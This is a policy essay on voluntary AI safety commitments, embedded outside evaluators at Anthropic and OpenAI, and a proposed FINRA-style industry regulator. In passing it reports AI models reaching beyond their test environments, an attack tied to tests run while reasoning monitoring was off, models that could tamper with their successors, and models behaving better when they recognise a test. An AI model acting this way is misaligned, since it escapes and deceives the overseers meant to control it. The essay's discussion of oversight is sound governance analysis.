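The next large pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific and more international. Sixteen companies signed it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The pledge again contained eight commitments, which Wang and colleagues group under three aims: better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency for outsiders.

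The core commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would assess the risks of its models, define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not reduce the risks enough, it would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model. This went well beyond the 2023 text. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

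Ten of the 16 met the deadline, at least in form: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with such policies in March 2025, including two that were not original signatories. Its list did not include Mistral, Samsung or Zhipu.

The timing suggests that the pledge made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened and so had little left to do, but most of the other seven published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A clear task with a public deadline seems to have produced more visible action than the broad promises of 2023.

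Publishing a framework takes fairly little effort, and the quality varied. xAI released a draft that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but took about six to publish it. California has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

Companies found it harder to keep publishing information once they had a product to launch. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google argued that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it in an open letter of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. The commitments did not define a release precisely, and nobody had the authority to interpret them and decide who was right.

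### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, well before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of safety levels, each with its own security measures and limits on deployment. Anthropic promised to test its models as they grew more capable. If a model reached a level for which the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training or delay the release until they were. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

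The February 2026 revision ended that. Under the new policy, *Time* reported, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish more about the risks of its models and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

The first condition matters more. In a close race, a company can usually find a rival that is level with it or ahead, and Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it is in the lead. So the policy might never require a pause, even if those leaders thought a catastrophe was quite likely.

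A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up with equally dangerous models and one fewer safety-minded company at the frontier. Rewriting the policy openly was also more honest than keeping the promise on paper and quietly ignoring it. But competitors were always likely to catch up with Anthropic at some point, and the earlier promise was valuable mainly because it would have applied then. A safeguard that a company gives up once it hurts its business is not a good replacement for a law.

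Anthropic removed its promise to pause before the occasion arose, so strictly speaking it did not break the promise. This may be a bigger weakness of voluntary commitments than outright breach, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, which it cannot do with a law.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul text, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds. Whether the new policy is compatible with that promise depends on those thresholds, which Anthropic sets itself.

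### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

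The accord describes four layers of controls, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers want, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
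2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The passage about hacking is a response to cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed of models reaching beyond their test environments. Mascellino counts four at Anthropic alone.

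The arrangement is sensible and resembles how banks organise their risk management. Each layer has someone to check its work, and the directors would get information from people other than the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have lacked such information before the attack on Hugging Face.

The phrase "as intended" leaves a large loophole, however. An auditor would test whether a company's controls do what the company designed them to do, not whether they are good enough. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on the tests that led to the attack. An auditor would have found a failure if OpenAI had meant the system to cover those tests, but could have approved the control if OpenAI had decided to leave them out.

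None of the four layers requires a company to stop anything, either. In Seoul, the companies had accepted that some models might be too dangerous to develop or deploy. The accord gives more detail on who should check the controls, but it has no equivalent promise about what happens if the checks go badly, beyond a general duty to fix problems. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

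### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is accurate if it means that breaking the accord would be wrong but not illegal. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. On firmer commitments, the accord only suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

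Trump promised reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR. The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

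The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", late notification or inadequate repairs. They also planned a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear how they would enforce the warning.

A president can pressure a company without a statute, for instance by criticising it in public or buying from its competitors, so the accord has more force than a promise in a blog post. But the president has to want to apply that pressure, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He also said that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, even though the accord he had just signed relies on external auditors.

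### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on five dates, according to a White House statement reported by Stan and The Jerusalem Post.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor has to finish, and who may read the report |
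| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether they are high enough |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The Seoul pledges suggest that deadlines like these can work, and most of the companies will probably meet them. But all five only require companies to set something up, not to produce a result. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it a narrow task with no end date, and still have kept its word. Outsiders would learn much more from the first finished audit than from six signed contracts.

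The December statement lists SpaceX where the accord lists xAI. This is the same AI developer under its parent's name, since xAI was already part of SpaceX when Musk signed in September as xAI's founder. But the fourth layer requires a committee of directors, and if that committee comes from SpaceX's board, its members will also be responsible for a very large rocket and satellite business.

### How people received the accord

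The signatories and their critics disagreed more about what should follow the accord than about its content. David Sacks seemed content with it and credited Trump's leadership. Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". He had called for the whole industry to slow down only two weeks earlier, so he presumably wanted much more than the accord contained.

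Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach altogether. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm to Americans was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". He thinks AI developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other while the public bears the harm. If he is right, better internal controls will achieve little, because executives who receive warnings will still fear falling behind.

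The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, was more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Pascal and Cato could both be right, because the accord may well improve safety at companies that had weak internal checks without reducing the pressure to release models quickly.

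### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain obtained its own pledge in December 2026. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The companies promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. The principles also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether they are binding.

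The principles are so broad that a company would find it hard to visibly break them. They are closer in this way to the 2023 White House text than to the Seoul commitments, even though Wang and colleagues had identified vague wording as a central flaw more than a year earlier.

### The five questions

The 2023 and Seoul pledges did not set up any body with members to appoint. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and forms its own board committee, while the administration chooses the task force. The companies therefore select everyone who will look closely at their models, since the task force has so far no announced right to inspect anything.

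Outsiders can see only what the companies publish, so Wang and colleagues could measure documentation but not conduct. The government may learn more once its reporting system is running, though it will depend on companies to report their own failures. None of the pledges gives anyone outside a company the power to stop a model. The Seoul signatories promised to stop themselves if necessary, but Anthropic has since loosened such a promise.

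The auditors' findings will go to the directors, and the companies have not committed to publishing them. A short public summary of each audit would take little work and would give future researchers better evidence to score than blog posts. It would also give the task force a way to notice if a company ignored its auditor. If a company did so now and someone found out, it would risk a reprimand from the White House and some bad press.

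## Outside evaluators and the plan for an industry-run regulator

Six developers have promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. As a first step, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in the autumn to take in embedded evaluators, who belong to another organisation but work in the company's offices and see some of what its staff see. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an authority that would write standards for testing AI and certify auditors.

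Both ideas come from finance. American bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks, and FINRA regulates brokerage firms. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and a firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop selling securities to the public. AI companies have so far borrowed these arrangements without the laws that make them compulsory in finance.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

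Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, gives three reasons for placing evaluators inside the company. A model can do harm within the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

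Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the facts of the attack support it. Questioning the finished model could not have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring was off during the tests.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for outside evaluation mainly on the grounds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

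### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October six employees of the nonprofit METR received desks and company hardware from Anthropic, along with roughly the access that its own risk assessment team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, details the terms. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customers' data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its rivals and because architecture rarely matters for judging risk. Otherwise, it encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

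Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

1. Evaluators with a narrow question get only what Anthropic decides to show them, and need its approval to publish.
2. Evaluators with broader access can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions within predefined categories, but the evaluators may say publicly whether they thought the redactions were justified.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access have the same publishing rights as the second tier. Only METR's team is at this level.

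Anthropic cannot block a METR report, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category it may remove. It can therefore take out the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in. METR is allowed to disclose how much access it had, which is the public's main protection against misuse of this power.

### What METR has published

METR's first review after the announcement came out on October 20. METR had started it under older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto over publication and an unlimited right to redact. Anthropic used neither, according to 春夏冬's article, although the review was quite critical.

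Anthropic had concluded that, as of mid-July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers want. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. METR had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report, which included examples of past misbehaviour and how the monitoring systems responded. These examples persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and it urged Anthropic to publish four of the omitted items.

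This is good evidence that access matters, because someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. It also shows that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic at least moderately.

The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

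Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since rivals would want to know its methods for speeding up AI research. Still, the public has to take METR's word on one of the most important questions in the field. METR also described Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds much broader than the predefined categories of October. Either this assessment ran on different terms, or the categories cover most of what an evaluator learns.

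Even so, the report raised concern that leading companies were close to using AI to build better AI without human help, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. What it announced on November 16 was a set of smaller pilots, each with its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

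- Apollo Research investigates whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reviews the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and manipulation.
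- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
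|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk team, minus a few categories | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of past runs |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Free with approved employees; OpenAI has to know about others | Unclear |
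| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Within set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls similar rights to explain its limitations essential to the deal.

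OpenAI may also get time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published. The principles for assessors that it released in September include this delay, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely allow such a delay because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. The delay is harder to defend if the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

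The rule on conversations is probably the most restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. If the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had told Apollo instead, Apollo could not have published their claim without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as records showing that the monitor was off.

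Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In her view, employees help outsiders learn what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

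One of Transluce's terms is better than anything Anthropic has announced. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly, so the committee will not have to rely on executives to report serious problems.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The restrictions on talking to employees were especially sensitive because a month earlier, on October 9, OpenAI had announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

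The Associated Press reported that the three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the researchers wrote that what OpenAI said about the dismissals might have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

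Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide who is right. Any company with valuable secrets needs rules on sharing them, and an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break those rules. But the episode understandably worried people, because an embedded evaluator relies on employees to volunteer awkward information. Those employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, concerned contact with an evaluator. That could make them more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds.

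Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, concluded more broadly that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but the weakness he identifies is real. OpenAI writes the rules on speaking to evaluators, investigates breaches of them, and employs everyone who might break them. A written promise not to punish good-faith disclosures to an embedded evaluator would help a lot, especially if someone outside the company could enforce it.

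### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

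METR's October review, published a month after Gyges wrote, makes the complaint about social ties less convincing. His point about revocation is stronger. METR's team works under an enforceable contract, so METR may be able to defend its right to publish while the contract lasts, but no law requires Anthropic to renew it or to replace METR with someone equally critical. OpenAI's pilots for Apollo and Transluce end after a few months unless OpenAI agrees to continue them, although OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

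Payment can have the same effect as the power to cancel. The standard cautionary example is credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that grade those bonds. An agency that gave harsh grades risked losing customers to a more generous one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. AI auditors could face the same pressure if developers choose and pay them.

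So far the funding is mixed. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier to refuse an unattractive contract. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The Information reported, in a story Mowshowitz cites, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which complicates Goodfire's position. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

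Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. In the long run, it wants a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators, but neither kind of funding exists yet. The company aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

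METR once described its role more modestly than its supporters do now. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR offered to support governments or other auditors who would run the tests it designed. Its access has improved greatly since then, but it still cannot make Anthropic act on its findings.

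### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, solves several of these problems by law. It is a private, nonprofit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and over 600,000 individual brokers in the United States. It took its present form in 2007, but Congress provided for bodies of this kind in the 1930s. The system works like this:

1. Federal law generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to join FINRA. Most of the firm's brokers have to pass qualifying exams.
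2. FINRA drafts rules, for example on how brokers may advertise or what they must tell customers. It submits them to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject them.
3. FINRA's examiners inspect firms regularly, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.
4. If FINRA finds a violation, it can fine a firm or broker, order compensation for customers, suspend them or expel them.
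5. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Members' fees pay for most of this, so FINRA has a conflict of interest too. Its rules therefore require governors from outside the industry to outnumber the industry's representatives on its board. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules or withdraw its registration.

Expulsion is a severe penalty because membership is compulsory. A broker expelled from a voluntary association could keep trading and might lose little. The threat of expulsion also makes smaller penalties enforceable, since a firm that refuses to pay a fine can eventually lose its business.

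### FINRA's record

FINRA can punish a well-known company. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for misleading them and for outages that locked them out of their accounts. This was FINRA's largest penalty ever, but it came to less than 4 percent of Robinhood's revenue that year. A leading AI developer would care little about a fine of that size and much more about a delay to a new model.

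FINRA has also missed some very large frauds. It and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering that he was stealing billions from investors. Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority, and the SEC, which did have authority over that business, also failed to catch it. Even a competent inspector can miss problems outside its remit, and an AI evaluator allowed to examine only certain models can likewise miss a danger in another model.

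Ordinary misconduct has not disappeared either. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The economists could do this study only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and nobody could do a similar study of AI developers.

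FINRA's private status has caused legal trouble as well. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. An AI industry body with compulsory powers would therefore need a public agency to supervise it.

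### Hassabis's proposal

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former government officials and technology experts, summarises the plan. Developers would submit a model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required to deploy a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

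Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the body's funding. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, he argued that the body would need a lot of money "to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for computing.

The two stages make sense together. Voluntary testing gives everyone time to find out which tests work, and mandatory testing then prevents a careless developer from gaining an advantage by opting out. But the industry can carry out only the first stage itself. Google cannot make testing a condition of selling AI in America, so the second stage depends on Congress or the administration.

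The thirty-day review also has an obvious gap given Apollo's argument, because a body that received models only shortly before release would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, unless it also had the right to inspect models during development.

### From a federal body to a private one

Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order then stalled inside the administration. On September 15, OpenAI said on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's idea.

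Most of what the public knows beyond that comes from anonymous sources. Citing people familiar with the matter, The Information reported on September 24 that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the working group has considered several well-known people as chief executive. Stan, who summarised the report, had not verified it independently.

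Stan cites further reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined, and it was unclear whether other developers could join or would have to. The authority had not launched by late September.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
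| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, later a condition of deployment in the US | Three founding companies; terms for others unknown |
| Funding | Mainly the industry | Mostly the industry | Not announced, but presumably the industry |
| Governing board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Not settled | Unknown |
| Inspection | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Tests up to thirty days before release | Standards for tests and auditors; no known right to inspect |
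| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not settled |
| Government's role | The SEC approves rules, hears appeals and supervises | Needed for the second stage | None |

The authority would copy FINRA's funding model and its role in writing standards. At least at first, it would lack the compulsory membership and public supervisor that give FINRA its power. Without them, it would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum with a more ambitious programme.

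A written standard would still be useful. For example, if all three companies agreed on what counts as a safety incident, outsiders could compare their records, and a company that left something out would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding. Standards for auditors could also discourage developers from hiring the most lenient firm they can find, which the accord leaves the companies free to do.

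But the developers would fund an authority that writes the standards, certifies the auditors and perhaps hears complaints about them. The developers would also pay those auditors to check them. Even if each step were honest, the system as a whole could still favor what the companies prefer.

### Five problems for any such body

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a FINRA-style body that answers to the SEC could be reasonable, but its designers have to solve five problems. Some of these problems are harder to solve when the authority is private.

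The most familiar is independence. Public governors help, but the article warns that their own conflicts of interest can shift over time and draw the board away from the public's priorities. It recommends separating three jobs the industry might be tempted to combine. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, developers could pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be run and financed separately. This would break the circle described above, but the reported plan gives the definitions to a body the developers are creating.

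National security has no good parallel in finance. FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas a test of a frontier model might reveal a new way of attacking a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a very attractive target for spies. Attackers have already targeted METR, which disclosed two security incidents this year. They stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Official supervision, which the three companies have given up, would make it easier to protect secret findings and share them with the right agencies, although too much control by intelligence agencies could hide risks that the public ought to know about.

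Foreign governments may not accept the authority's verdicts. According to the article, officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will probably be reluctant to let an American body, funded by American companies, set international standards. On September 22, two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The public may also have doubts if the authority tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons but ignores jobs and privacy.

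An industry body's clearest advantages are access and talent, since its members own the models and employ most of the people who know how to test them. Companies can start sharing both immediately, but if sharing is voluntary, they can also withhold them for any given release. FINRA's examiners do not need a firm's goodwill to see its books, so it would be strange to call the authority an AI version of FINRA if its staff needed companies' goodwill to examine their models.

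FINRA can check whether a broker holds enough capital because the rules specify how to calculate the amount, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control. A good score on a company's tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore worries that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop real standards instead of relying on an expert's opaque judgment. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report are a good example of what concerns her.

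EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, raised a more practical difficulty. Many AI products combine a model with software that lets it perform tasks, and better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An authority that certified only the model could miss much of what the product can do. A one-time certification is also of little use for a system that changes every few weeks.

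A government regulator would face the same scientific uncertainty, so this is a reason not to treat any certificate as proof of safety, whoever issues it, rather than a reason to leave the job to Congress. A public agency would at least have to justify its methods openly and could be sued over them, whereas a private authority could keep using a flattering test for as long as its members liked the results.

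### Open models, rivals and the case for speed

Smaller developers fear instead that the authority might become too powerful. The leading companies could write standards that suit their own products and are expensive for anyone else to meet. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused them of forming a "cartel" and asked "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with those companies, but any company in a position to notice the problem would also be a competitor.

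Open-source developers are especially vulnerable to restrictive standards because anyone can download and modify the model weights they publish, so they cannot monitor most users or withdraw a model after an accident. A standard that required developers to log all use, or to switch a model off within an hour, would only inconvenience OpenAI but would make open release impossible. If the government later required certification for deployment, the three founders could in effect have banned a rival way of distributing AI.

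There is a safety reason to treat open models strictly, because nobody can recall them, but companies that charge for access to their models should not decide alone how much risk justifies keeping free ones off the market. Open-source developers could sit on the authority's board, and the toughest requirements could apply only to models above a certain level of capability, so that a university laboratory would not need a compliance department. The authority also has a legal reason to include open-source developers. FINRA's members have some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises their rules, but an unsupervised group of competitors that shut out a rival would have much less.

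The best argument for the authority is that nothing else is ready. Even if Congress soon created a regulator with a generous budget, the agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay extremely well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a format for incident reports within weeks, and revise a test as soon as models learned to beat it. A federal rule might take years to write and be outdated by the time it took effect.

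Speed helps most where the companies have little reason to disagree. They probably don't need a new institution to share a reporting form, since they can already do that through the Forum. It is harder to make a founding member postpone a valuable release that failed a test. The three companies could prepare for that now by signing contracts that let the authority publish a failed test and impose a delay, although they would need good antitrust lawyers and probably some help from the government, which they have chosen to leave out of their plan.

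## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without government help, and economists have measured some of the results. The American chemical industry wrote its own environmental code and for years did not punish companies that ignored it. Nuclear power companies created an inspection body backed by a federal regulator. Advertisers created a court-like body that can refer uncooperative companies to the FTC.

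### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt other chemical companies too. Polls showed that few people could tell one company from another unless they lived near a plant, and the industry's approval rating fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it required every member to adopt.

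The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much, and in principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress. A board member of the trade association that ran the programme described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules but had never done so.

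Economists would expect two problems with a programme like Responsible Care. One is free-riding, or gaining from the industry's good name without paying for it. Suppose ten companies share a reputation, and a clean-up that costs one company $10 million is worth $3 million to each of the ten. If all of them clean up, each pays $10 million and gains $30 million. But a company that holds back saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, so it does better by letting the others pay. A penalty of more than $7 million would make cleaning up the better choice, but Responsible Care had no penalty.

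The other problem is adverse selection, in which the worst performers join for protection. A heavy polluter is more likely than a clean company to face protests or a lawsuit, and membership helps it argue that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks on members, it can get this protection for little more than the membership fee. Outsiders cannot tell clean members from polluters, so a clean company gains less by joining.

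### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test these predictions because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160. The comparison worked like this:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol.
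2. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and compared the plant's real emissions with that figure.
3. They combined the plants' results into a score for each company and measured how much the score improved from year to year.
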